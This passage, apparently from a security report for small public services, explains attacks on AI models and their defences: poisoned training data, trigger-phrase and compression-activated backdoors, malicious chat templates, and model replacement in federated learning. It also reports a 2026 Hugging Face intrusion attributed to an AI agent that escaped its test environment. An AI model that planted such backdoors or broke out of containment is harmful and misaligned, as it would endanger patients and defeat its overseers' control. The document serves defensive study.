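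A restricted loader refuses any instruction that isn't on an approved list, so some harmless models won't open. The PickleBall loader failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from the YOLO family, which detects objects in images. A farm-advice service might well want a YOLO model to count pests in photographs.

The district can avoid most of this by accepting only Safetensors and GGUF files. If a model exists only as a Pickle file, a technician can convert it once, on a spare computer with no network connection or stored passwords. The technician should also not turn on the setting that lets Transformers, a widely used library for running models, execute code from a model's repository.

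This does not protect against hostile code in the surrounding software. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how attackers published versions of the Ultralytics package, which many programs use to run YOLO models, with a cryptocurrency miner hidden in them. Users raised the alarm in public discussion threads. The paper also analyses 753 posts from such discussions and finds that unsafe file loading was among the most frequent problems. Developers usually had a fix for software problems but seldom for problems in the model or its data.

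### Instructions hidden in a chat template

The chat template is a small program that runs for every request. It joins the operator's instructions, the user's question and the earlier answers into the single text that the model processes, with markers to separate them. GGUF files store the template with the weights, and few users look at it.

Fogel and colleagues altered templates to add hidden instructions whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase, the templates worked as before, and the researchers did not change the model's weights. In a clinic, the phrase might be the brand name of a medicine, and the hidden instruction might be to recommend twice the normal dose. A nurse would see her question and a confident answer, but not the instruction.

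The researchers tested 18 models from seven families on four programs that run models. With the trigger phrase present, factual accuracy fell from 90 percent to 15 percent on average. In another test, the models included web addresses of the attacker's choosing more than 80 percent of the time. Performance on ordinary questions did not measurably change. The attack also worked on models with tool calling, though its success rate varied. In one benchmark, it was 61 and 69 percent for two models but 19 percent for a third.

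Filters that inspect the user's message cannot stop this, because the template adds its instructions after the user writes it. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, and the one whose scan results they published had passed the repository's scans without a warning. They later removed the files. They also reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, neither of which had committed to a fix by the time of publication.

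A template is readable text, so a technician can extract it from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's repository in a few minutes. The researchers' altered block was under ten lines long and would stand out. They doubt that the method works on a large scale, because many organisations change templates for good reasons and every change would raise an alarm. But a district that runs three or four models can check each difference by hand.

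### How a model learns a trigger

Hidden behaviour in the weights comes from training. A training program shows the model a piece of text, measures the error in its prediction of what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. An attacker could add a few hundred examples in which an unusual phrase precedes a wrong dose to thousands of ordinary examples that give the right dose.

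total error = error on ordinary examples + error on poisoned examples

A model that always gives the right dose makes errors on the poisoned examples, while one that always gives the wrong dose makes errors on the far more numerous ordinary examples. Total error is lowest when the model gives the right dose unless the phrase is present, so training moves the weights towards that rule. Training on the ordinary examples doesn't correct this behaviour because none of them contain the phrase.

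This is also why accuracy tests miss a backdoor. Suppose the trigger phrase appears in one of every 100,000 questions that nurses ask. A test of 1,000 typical questions then has about a 1 percent chance of including it. Even if it does, one extra wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice. The attacker can use the phrase at any time, or can choose in advance a phrase that a particular group of patients is likely to mention.

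Someone with access to a model's finished weights can also tamper with them directly, without poisoning the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers altered 1.1 percent of a model's weights to insert false medical information. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements, and the model still performed about as well on other medical tasks. A volunteer who compresses models for others would have the same access.

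### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues that simulated a data-poisoning attack. They planted false medical statements in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the academic medical centre where the researchers work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the corrupted models did just as well on standard tests as clean ones.

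The planted text made the models more likely to repeat false medical claims to anyone who asked about the subject. It needed no secret phrase, so the danger differs slightly from that of a backdoor. The simulation does not show how easily an attacker could get false pages into the data a developer actually uses.

A percentage can understate the attacker's effort, since 0.001 percent of a huge dataset is still a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

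Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models more training text, as is normal practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, each pairing a trigger with meaningless text. They then measured how much less predictable a model's writing became when the trigger appeared.

All the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models, with 13 billion weights, were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text for the largest models and 0.0035 percent for the smallest.

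Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. They trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples they needed. If a district adapts a model on its own records, an insider may be able to slip a few hundred poisoned examples into a collection that nobody reads in full.

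The 250 figure may not hold in other settings. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one, such as changing the dose of one medicine, may take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later safety training that most published models undergo. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The study also did not include models with more than 13 billion weights, though few clinics could run one.

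*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 article by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, applies such findings to medicine. It draws on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks, and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system, typically with a success rate of at least 60 percent. These numbers come from laboratory experiments, many on general image and language benchmarks. They also cover very different models and kinds of training, so the lower limit of 100 doesn't apply everywhere. For example, Souly and colleagues' attack on early training failed with 100 poisoned samples.

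The evidence that attacks go undetected for 6 to 12 months is even weaker. The figure comes from expert judgement, according to the article's note on its method, and no hospital has measured it. Yet one passage lists it among the empirical findings. The estimates also vary by scenario, from 3 to 6 months for a scheduling program to more than a year for a poisoned model from a commercial vendor.

The vendor scenario is the most relevant to small operators. An attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while a company trains a medical model, which 50 to 200 institutions then buy. Each institution adapts the model to its own patients, but the backdoor created by the poisoned samples survives. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario medium confidence. No such attack is on record in health care, and the scenario relies on one study of durable backdoors and on the SolarWinds case, in which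 attackers tampered with a software company's updates. Abtahi and colleagues also discuss poisoning through the updates that sites share in federated learning.

### Backdoors that compression switches on

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still miss a backdoor that appears only in the compressed version. Compression rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. If these values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. Many full-size models that behave differently can therefore become identical when compressed. An attacker can use this to prepare a full-size model that behaves well but has a backdoor once compressed.

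In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor can stay hidden until a model is compressed. They trained two translation models of just over a billion weights, small enough to run on cheap hardware, to confuse "friend" and "enemy" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. The full-size models made no such errors in the tests, but after compression they reversed up to 85 percent of the labels.

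Dardini and colleagues used artificial messages, which may have made the pattern easier to learn than it would be in real ones, and the attack's success varied with the model and the compression method. Even so, the example applies readily to public services. A clinic or farm-advice centre might use a similar model to translate guidance into a local language. Swapping "before" and "after" in an instruction about food and medicine would change only one word and leave the sentence fluent. Common measures of translation quality count how many words match a reference translation, so the swap would barely lower the score.

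*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an attack of this type on GGUF compression. An outside attacker doesn't know which compression method a victim will choose, so they have to target popular ones, such as the 4-bit method that SentinelLABS found on many open Ollama servers.

Attackers can also use adapters. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a malicious adapter for a trustworthy base model. It behaved properly with the full-size model but changed certain decisions once the model was compressed. In one example, a content-screening adapter marked prohibited material as safe, and in another, an adapter chose the wrong function in a tool call. The wrong answers were correctly formatted, so nothing in their format would cause the receiving software to reject them. The attacker didn't need to control the base model or know the operator's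 exact compression settings.

This attack needed no secret phrase because compressing the model triggered it. The attacker chose only the subject, so testing the compressed model on that subject would have exposed the attack.

### Dependence on one repository

A clinic that takes its model from Hugging Face depends on the security of Hugging Face as well as on the honesty of the model's developer. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of its production systems and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire attack. Eleven days later, Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) attributed the attack to an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment.

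Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The first claim is weaker, since finding no evidence of a change does not confirm that every file is intact. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributes the same assurance to the company.

An operator that had recorded a checksum for each model before the intrusion could download the files again and compare checksums instead of relying on that assurance. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens, the secret codes that programs use to log in to the site. A district should therefore know which of its machines hold a token. Most nodes don't need one if they receive their models from the district's own server. A local copy also lets technicians reinstall a broken node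 while the repository is offline.

### Checksums, signatures and records of origin

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from an entire file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing one weight in the model gives a completely different code. If a technician's result matches the developer's, the technician has the same file that the developer used to calculate the checksum. The comparison is free and takes about a minute. It gives little protection if the checksum comes from the same web page as the file, because an attacker who can replace one can replace both.

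A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An attacker who breaks into the repository cannot produce a valid signature for a new file without the secret key. The technician still needs to get the right public key from a reliable source, and an attacker who steals the secret key could make a tampered file look genuine.

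Developers' checksums and signatures don't work well for files that volunteers have compressed, because compression changes the whole file and even an honest volunteer's version won't match them. A signed provenance record could instead state which original file was compressed, which program compressed it and who ran the program. Fogel and colleagues note that conventional software has an established standard for such records, called SLSA, but that GGUF files circulate without signatures or records of how they were made.

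The technicians can solve this by compressing the model themselves. They download the developer's original, check it and run the conversion program once for the whole district. At full size, a model with 8 billion weights takes about 18 hours to download at 2 megabits per second. A university or ministry with a faster connection could download and convert the model for several districts.

A bill of materials for a model lists its components, such as the base model and its version, the known training datasets, the adapters, the compression method and the checksum of each file. The list doesn't detect tampering, but if somebody later discovers a malicious adapter, the district can use it to find which of its 200 nodes run that adapter without sending a technician to check every machine.

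In a hypothetical example, a university group trains a medical model on text from the web. Without the group's knowledge, an attacker has planted 250 pages in that text that teach the model to give a wrong dose whenever a question mentions a certain brand of medicine. The model does well on its tests, so the group signs the file and publishes it. The district's technicians verify the signature, record the checksum and install the model in 60 clinics. The checks correctly show that the file came from the university and hasn't changed since, but they can't detect the poisoning because the weights were already poisoned when the group signed the file.

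Signing can give false confidence in a case like Dardini and colleagues' translation models. The developer signs a full-size model that passes its tests, and the technicians compress it correctly and sign the compressed model, which contains the backdoor.

### Testing the model that the clinics will run

Technicians on a small budget cannot realistically find an unknown trigger by trial and error. If the trigger is one of 50,000 words and they test each word with 20 questions, the model must generate a million answers. At five seconds per answer, this takes one computer 58 days. If the trigger is two words long, there are 2.5 billion possible combinations.

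It makes more sense to test the subjects where a wrong answer would do the most harm. Li and colleagues propose running the same questions through the full-size and compressed models and comparing both sets of answers with the known correct ones. If the compressed model makes noticeably more errors on some group of questions, the operator rejects it. The test has to use the exact settings the clinics will use, and technicians must repeat it when they change the compression method.

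A doctor and a pharmacist in the district could write 200 questions about doses, drug interactions and danger signs in children, using the brand names, place names and languages that patients use. At 30 seconds per answer, running the questions through both versions takes a little over three hours, most of it unattended. Writing them is most of the work, but the district can reuse them for each new model. It should keep them private, since an attacker who knows the questions could tamper with a model without changing its answers to them.

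Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models from different suppliers side by side and sending their disagreements to a clinician, reasoning that an attacker is unlikely to have poisoned all of them. They describe the idea as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost. A clinic computer that can barely hold one model cannot do this for every question, but the district office could run a sample of questions through several models overnight.

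Checking a model's answers works regardless of how the model went wrong. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press account of the *Nature Medicine* study, recommends checking them independently against biomedical knowledge graphs (databases of medical facts and the links between them). A clinic could start with a simpler check, an ordinary program that looks up each dose in the national medicines list and warns the nurse if the model's answer is outside the permitted range. This would catch a doubled dose whether it came from an altered template or poisoned training data, but not bad advice that contains no number, such as telling a mother to wait until Monday.

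## Attacks on training shared between sites

Checksums and test questions help the district check a model that comes from outside. But 20 of its clinics also train a shared model through federated learning, and any one of them can tamper with the weights that all 20 will use.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The coordinator multiplies each site's update by the site's share of the data and adds the results to the old model. Each of the 20 clinics has a 0.05 share. Suppose one weight in the model is 0.50, and 19 clinics propose raising it by 0.10 while one proposes lowering it by 0.10. The new value is 0.50 + 0.05 × (19 × 0.10 − 0.10) = 0.59. It would have been 0.60 if all 20 had proposed raising it, so a clinic that disagrees by a normal amount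 makes little difference.

All the sites must start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged two models trained to recognise handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random weights, but better than either model when they had started from the same ones.

### How one clinic can take over the average

The attacker may be a clerk, someone who has broken into the clinic's server, or a thief who has tampered with the machine. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes two methods of attack. The attacker can falsify the clinic's records, which the normal training program then turns into an update, or write the update directly. Writing it directly gives the attacker more power because they can choose any numbers.

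Suppose the attacker wants to move the weight from 0.50 to 3.50. If the clinic sends an update of 3, the coordinator averages it with the other 19 updates, so it moves the weight by only 0.15. If the clinic multiplies its update by 20 and sends 60, the weight moves by the full 3. The clinic can do this for every weight, and if the other 19 updates are near zero, the shared model becomes the attacker's model. Honest updates shrink towards zero late in training, when the model has already learned most of what it can from the records.

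*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes and names the model replacement attack, in which a malicious site multiplies its update so that the attacker's model replaces the shared one when the sites' updates are averaged. The attack works in a single round and is most effective near the end of training. Multiplying the update by a smaller number replaces the shared model only partly but can still plant a backdoor.

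*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single dishonest site can make a weighted average of the sites' updates take any value, whatever the weights. If the site knows the other updates, it can send one that cancels them and adds the result it wants.

A simple defence is to limit the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes. An update that changes one weight by 0.6 and another by 0.8 has length 1. If the coordinator shrinks every longer update to length 1 before averaging, one dishonest clinic out of 20 can move the average by at most 0.05 per round, so a total shift of 5 takes at least 100 rounds. Three dishonest clinics working together need at least 34.

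Training may run for enough rounds for a patient attacker to build up a backdoor through small changes. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used 101 to 243 rounds to train models across small groups of hospitals. Honest clinics' training would counteract changes that made the model worse for their own patients, but it would hardly oppose a backdoor, because their records don't contain its trigger. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attacker who trains the backdoor from the start to fit within the limit on the size of each site's update. The coordinator can tighten this limit, but that slows honest learning as well as the attack.

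When each clinic's share depends on its record count, the defence also relies on clinics reporting those counts honestly. If each of the 20 clinics has 500 records and one claims 9,500, that clinic's share rises from 5 to 50 percent, and it can make the same shift in 10 rounds. The district can give every clinic an equal share or check the counts against its own registers.

### Replacing the average

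A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, and a robust rule is one that tolerates such participants. Suppose five clinics propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 to the same weight.

| Rule | What the coordinator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the five values and divides by five | 10.8 |
| Median | Sorts the values and takes the middle one | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the lowest and highest value and averages the rest | 1.03 |
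| Krum | Picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |

For a whole model, the coordinator applies the median or trimmed mean to each weight separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy these rules can preserve. If each of m sites has n records and a fraction α of the sites is dishonest, no method can push the error below roughly

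α/√n + 1/√(n·m)

The term α/√n is the error that dishonest sites add, and 1/√(n·m) is the error that limited data cause even when every site is honest. With 20 clinics (m = 20), 400 records each (n = 400) and one dishonest clinic (α = 0.05), the first term is 0.0025 and the second is about 0.011, so the attack adds little to the ordinary error. This comparison is rough because the formula leaves out constant factors. The trimmed mean reaches this limit for the best-behaved kind of training problem.

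Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The coordinator assumes that f of the n participating sites are dishonest. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and keeps only the update with the lowest score. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The updates from the two clinics that sent 1.0 score 0.01 each, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each, and the update of 50 scores about 4,800.

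Krum's guarantee requires n to be at least 2f + 3. Krum then scores each update against at least f + 1 neighbours, so every score includes at least one honest clinic's update, and dishonest clinics can't get an update selected just by agreeing with each other. Four sites can't tolerate any dishonest sites, five can tolerate one, and 20 can tolerate eight.

### Honest clinics that look like attackers

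The proofs for these rules assume that all honest sites draw their records from the same population, but clinics serve different populations. Suppose three of the 20 clinics serve fishing villages where a parasitic disease is common, and the other 17 almost never see it. In one round, the three propose raising a weight that helps to recognise the disease by 1.0, and the others propose no change. The average is 0.15, so the model gradually learns the disease. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values, so both rules discard the change. Three colluding attackers could have sent the same values, so the coordinator cannot tell from these values alone whether the change is honest.

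A strange update may come from a software bug or biases in local data rather than an attacker, according to the conference version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). The technicians should therefore ask the clinic about its patients and equipment before they exclude it.

Disagreement among honest sites also makes attacks easier. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest sites send updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, so the weight should rise. Two dishonest sites send −4 and −2. The median of all five updates is −0.1, so the weight falls, even though most sites are honest and the median is an honest site's update.

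### Tests on hospital data

Most tests of robust rules use 20 to 100 artificial sites. Malkani's experiment is closer to what a small public service would run because it uses the real divisions between hospitals or regions in three medical datasets. It is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Malkani compared plain averaging with seven robust rules and made each site the attacker in turn. The attackers trained on wrong labels, reversed their updates, sent random noise or used subtler changes.

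| Data | Sites | Largest site's share of the data | Points lost with plain averaging | Points lost with robust rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 | 41% | 6.6 | 6.0 to 8.4 |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 | 29% | 8.8 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Skin lesions | 6 | 53% | 9.4 | 2.2 to 5.5 |

These are average losses from one attacker when every site counts equally. With four hospitals, the robust rules gave hardly any protection, and Malkani couldn't use Krum.

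Robust rules also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On the skin data, plain averaging scored 49.6 percent without an attack, the median 44.3 percent and Krum 23.2 percent. Because the median started so much lower, its accuracy under attack was within about two points of plain averaging's. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from a reference point, did better, scoring 49.4 percent without an attack and losing no more than 5.5 points with one. A district could start with the length limit, which is similar to centred clipping.

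The robust rules gave less weight to whichever site's updates lay farthest from the rest, whatever its size. On the heart data, they gave the smallest hospital, a Swiss site with 30 training patients, 49 to 66 percent of an equal share of influence. On the skin data, the median cut the largest centre to 48 percent of an equal share.

Giving larger hospitals more weight can hand control to one of them. In a weighted median, the coordinator sorts the proposed values and picks the one at which the running total of data shares reaches half. If one centre has 53 percent of the data, its value is always chosen. Even with no attack, another centre's accuracy was 43.1 percent with the weighted median, compared with 74.3 percent with weighted averaging. When the dominant centre attacked, the model did little better than random guessing. Malkani recommends first removing outliers with every site counting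 equally, then weighting the remaining updates by data share.

Excluding a dishonest site also weakens the model, because the site's honest data are lost too. Malkani measured this loss by repeating the training without the attacking site. When the largest skin centre attacked, robust rules with equal shares lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its images were missing and 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack. A district with 20 equal clinics would probably lose much less by excluding one.

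Average results can hide harm to particular patients. In one attack on the heart data, the dishonest hospital kept its changes within the normal spread of honest ones. The worst-served honest hospital was unaffected under plain averaging but lost 9.5 points under the median. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that robust rules usually catch large outliers but may miss subtle manipulation. The coordinator should therefore check accuracy at each clinic separately. Malkani used simple models and didn't test backdoors, so the results don't show how well these rules would stop one.

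Other recent tests used more sites or different data, though none used crop data. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), one attacker among 11 honest sites sent random noise. Plain averaging failed completely, while the median reached about 60 percent accuracy and the trimmed mean nearly 80 percent. In *XFED* (2026), the measure of attack impact under a robust rule called SignGuard rose from 22 to 73 when the proportion of dishonest sites rose from 5 to 20 percent, which in the district would be an increase from one dishonest clinic to four.

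*BRFID* (2026) suggests that a coordinator could find an attacker by testing each site's model separately. Three sites trained a network intrusion detector from decision trees, and one of them deliberately mislabelled up to 60 percent of its examples. The shared model stayed accurate, but the accuracy of the attacker's own model fell from 99.96 to 84.33 percent. Like other accuracy tests, these separate tests would probably miss a backdoor.

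### What an update reveals about patients

A clinic's update can also reveal its patients' records. A simple model might multiply each item in a record by a weight and add up the results. When the clinic trains this model on one patient, each weight changes in proportion to the item it multiplies, so the update is a scaled copy of the record. For example, if the items are 2, 0 and 5, the weights change in the ratio 2:0:5.

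McMahan and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2016. If a model has a separate weight for each word, the weights that change show exactly which words a user typed. In a clinic that trains on nurses' notes, a change in the weight for "tuberculosis" means the word appeared in someone's notes.

Training on many patients combines their effects on the update, which makes them harder to separate. Small clinics and clinics that send an update after only a few records are therefore more exposed. For larger models, an attacker can search for records that would have produced the update. Sen and Dasgupta warn that the attacker may control the coordinator's server or be working with other sites in the federation.

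Someone may also be able to work out from the finished model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If all the records came from an HIV clinic, that alone would reveal the person's diagnosis.

### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides each clinic's update from the coordinator but lets the coordinator calculate the total. In a common version, each pair of clinics secretly agrees on a random number. One clinic adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total.

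| Clinic | True update | Random numbers | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +7 and +5 | 13.0 |
| B | 0.9 | −7 and +3 | −3.1 |
| C | 1.1 | −5 and −3 | −6.9 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Real systems choose the random numbers from a huge range, so that the masked values reveal nothing about the true ones. The protection fails if enough participants cooperate with the coordinator. If A and B share their updates with it, it can subtract them from the total to find C's. The random numbers also don't cancel if a clinic loses its connection partway through a round, so the system needs a way to recover.

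Secure aggregation does nothing about what the total or the finished model reveals. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how far any one patient's record can change the result and then adding random noise. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for every possible result:

probability with the patient's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one patient's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. At ε = 1, it can raise the probability by a factor of up to about 2.7.

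The noise makes the model less accurate, and small clinics lose the most. Suppose a clinic limits each patient's effect to 1 and adds noise with a typical size of 10 to the sum. The noise is then 0.02 per patient for a clinic with 500 patients but 0.33 for one with 30, where it could easily drown out what the model learns from the clinic's records.

*Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, seven of which used differential privacy. In one of the seven, researchers added it to a model that outlined brain tumours, using scans from 13 institutions. The model became less accurate but still performed adequately.

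### Privacy against detection

Secure aggregation conflicts with most defences against dishonest clinics, because the coordinator needs the individual updates to calculate a median, run Krum or shrink an update that is too long. If the five clinics that sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 used secure aggregation, the coordinator would receive only the total of 54. It might suspect a problem, but it couldn't tell which clinic was responsible. The clinics could limit the length of their own updates before masking them, but a dishonest clinic would skip that step and could also skip adding the noise that differential privacy requires.

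One compromise is to divide the 20 clinics into five groups of four and use secure aggregation within each group. The coordinator sees five group averages and takes their median. One dishonest clinic can spoil only its own group's average, and the median can tolerate two spoiled groups. But an average of four clinics reveals more about each clinic than an average of 20, and the coordinator can identify a suspicious group but not the clinic responsible. The method is of little use to small federations, since six hospitals make only three pairs and can tolerate only one attacker.

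*Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compare encrypted updates and flag unusual ones without revealing their contents. These methods require more computing power and expertise than most districts have. Alternatively, the coordinator's program can run in a protected area of the processor that even the server's administrator can't read. Sen and Dasgupta note that such areas slow the program down and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

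The defence that performed well in *Fast, Private, and Protected* gives each site a reputation score and restores the model after an attack. It works with secure aggregation because it doesn't compare individual updates. The attacker's score stayed around 0.05, while honest sites scored at least 0.85. The researchers tested it with only 12 sites, so its performance in larger groups is unproven.

Whether clinics should hide their updates from the coordinator depends on whom they distrust. If the coordinator is a ministry that can already open the same patient records, hiding updates protects very little, and the clinics would do better to let it inspect them. Secure aggregation matters much more if the coordinator is a company or a foreign university, and the clinics could then apply it within groups and accept weaker detection of malicious updates.

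### Training without a coordinator

The coordinator is itself a target. An attacker who controls its server can read the updates, change the model or stop the training. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum simply assumes that the server is reliable. Perin and colleagues describe an alternative, peer-to-peer training, in which each site exchanges models directly with a few neighbours. After training on its own data, a site calculates:

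new model = (1 − ρ) × own model + ρ × robust combination of neighbours' models

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the site relies on its neighbours. The robust combination may be a median or a trimmed mean.

Training without a central coordinator has no single point of failure, but each site sees only a few models, so an attacker needs fewer dishonest sites to defeat its defences. Suppose each of 20 clinics exchanges models with four others and applies Krum to those four models and its own. Krum can then tolerate one dishonest neighbour, so two dishonest clinics can break the guarantee for any clinic that has both as neighbours. A central coordinator applying Krum to all 20 models could tolerate eight dishonest clinics. If strangers can join the network, an attacker can also invent extra sites, so the district would have to approve every member.

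Peer-to-peer training doesn't solve the privacy problem, since neighbouring sites see the models that a coordinator would have seen. Sites can encrypt their updates and combine them jointly, but Perin and colleagues note that the sites must then manage shared keys. For a team of three technicians, managing keys could be harder than protecting one central server.

*Node Learning* (Kanjo and Aslanov, 2026) proposes that devices exchange what they have learned whenever they are in contact and the exchange is useful. It points to long-range radio links that carry data over kilometres on very little power, which could suit farm sensors. It is a concept paper and doesn't test attacks, so it gives no evidence that the approach is safe for a farm-advice service.

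### How much federated training takes place

Few public services appear to train models this way. Of the 68 cancer-imaging studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed, six (8.8 percent) trained across separate sites. Most of the others simulated the sites, typically by dividing one dataset into parts on the researchers' own computers.

Reviews in other fields of health care found a similar gap. In *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, 13 percent of the reviewed studies reported real clinical deployment. Of the 22 studies in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, nine used real data from several sites and eight relied mainly on simulation. The real data may have been held on one computer, so nine is an upper estimate of how many studies ran a real federation. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* found that mental-health studies mostly used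 small or simulated groups, with few pilots on real phones. *Federated Learning in Public Health* found only 19 eligible studies worldwide.

These reviews count published research, so they may miss services that use federated learning without writing about it. They also don't cover schools or farm advice. Even so, attacks on federated training are probably a much smaller risk to public services today than open model servers. Abtahi and colleagues' example of a compromised hospital in a federation is also hypothetical.

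Shared training can still benefit small sites greatly. In Malkani's tests, one hospital's accuracy on its own heart patients was up to 34 points lower when it stayed out of the federation. How much a district gains from shared training depends on what its clinics could do otherwise. If the district already holds the clinics' records in one system and may lawfully train on them, it can train the model there and avoid most of these attacks.

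Slow connections also limit what the clinics can train together. Unless they train only a small adapter, each update to a language model is as large as the full-size model, and sending it takes at least as long as downloading the model. Small models that classify or forecast are therefore more realistic.

Rounds also have to wait for clinics to come online. If the 20 clinics connect as often as the rest of the fleet, 12 are online daily, five weekly and three monthly. A coordinator that waits for all of them can complete one round a month, so 101 rounds would take more than eight years. Using only the 12 daily clinics would cut this to just over three months, but Krum could then tolerate four dishonest clinics instead of eight. Training would also leave out data from the eight clinics with the worst connections, which are likely to be the most remote and may have the most unusual patients.

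## Theft of and tampering with devices on site

Remote clinics are often hard to guard as well as hard to reach. A data centre has guards, locked racks and a record of everyone who enters. In the invented district, a clinic might keep its server under the reception desk, a school might keep one in a cupboard with the key on a nail, and a farm adviser might carry a tablet in a bag on a motorcycle.

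Many hardware protections are designed for machines in a data centre. The security features that *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes for AMD's cloud servers rely on the company that houses the machine to keep intruders away from it, and they don't cover attacks by someone who physically holds it.

### What physical access allows

If a server's disk isn't encrypted, a thief can take it out and read it on another computer. The login password doesn't prevent this, because the operating system that checks it isn't running. Besides patient records and nurses' past questions, the disk may hold the passwords and keys that the node uses to log in to the record system, the cloud model and the district's tunnel. These can do more harm than the records, because the thief can use them until someone cancels them.

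An intruder who has an hour alone with a server can also replace its software and leave the server where it is. Staff might never notice the change, whereas they would notice a theft the next morning.

The thief can also copy the model's weights. This reveals nothing if the model is open-weight, but a copy of a private model lets an attacker test inputs on their own computer until one fools it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that the same input then works on every other device with that model. In a preliminary test, existing defences gave some protection against attackers without a copy of the model. Against attackers with a copy, all of them failed except retraining the model separately for each device, which is expensive.

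Zhang and colleagues propose giving each device a slightly different version of the model, which cut the success of such attacks by 49 percent on average. The district would then have up to 200 different model files, each with its own checksum, to stop about half the attacks.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies from 2019 to 2025. About half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of the model as intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack studies. Roughly a third of the attack studies concerned deceptive inputs, but the review found no defence study for them. A clinic that runs a free model has little need for protection against copying, but a deceptive input could harm its patients.

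Someone who moves a moisture probe from the soil to a bucket of water can leave a crop dry even though every program on the node works correctly. If each probe has its own key, the node can refuse a swapped probe, but it can't detect that a genuine probe has been moved. Comparing the probe's readings with those of neighbouring probes is more likely to reveal this. Manipulated photographs of crops raise a similar problem for diagnosis apps.

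### Secure Boot

When a device starts, a small program built permanently into the chip runs first. With Secure Boot, this program checks the digital signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system is running. If an intruder has replaced one of these programs, the check fails and the device doesn't start normally.

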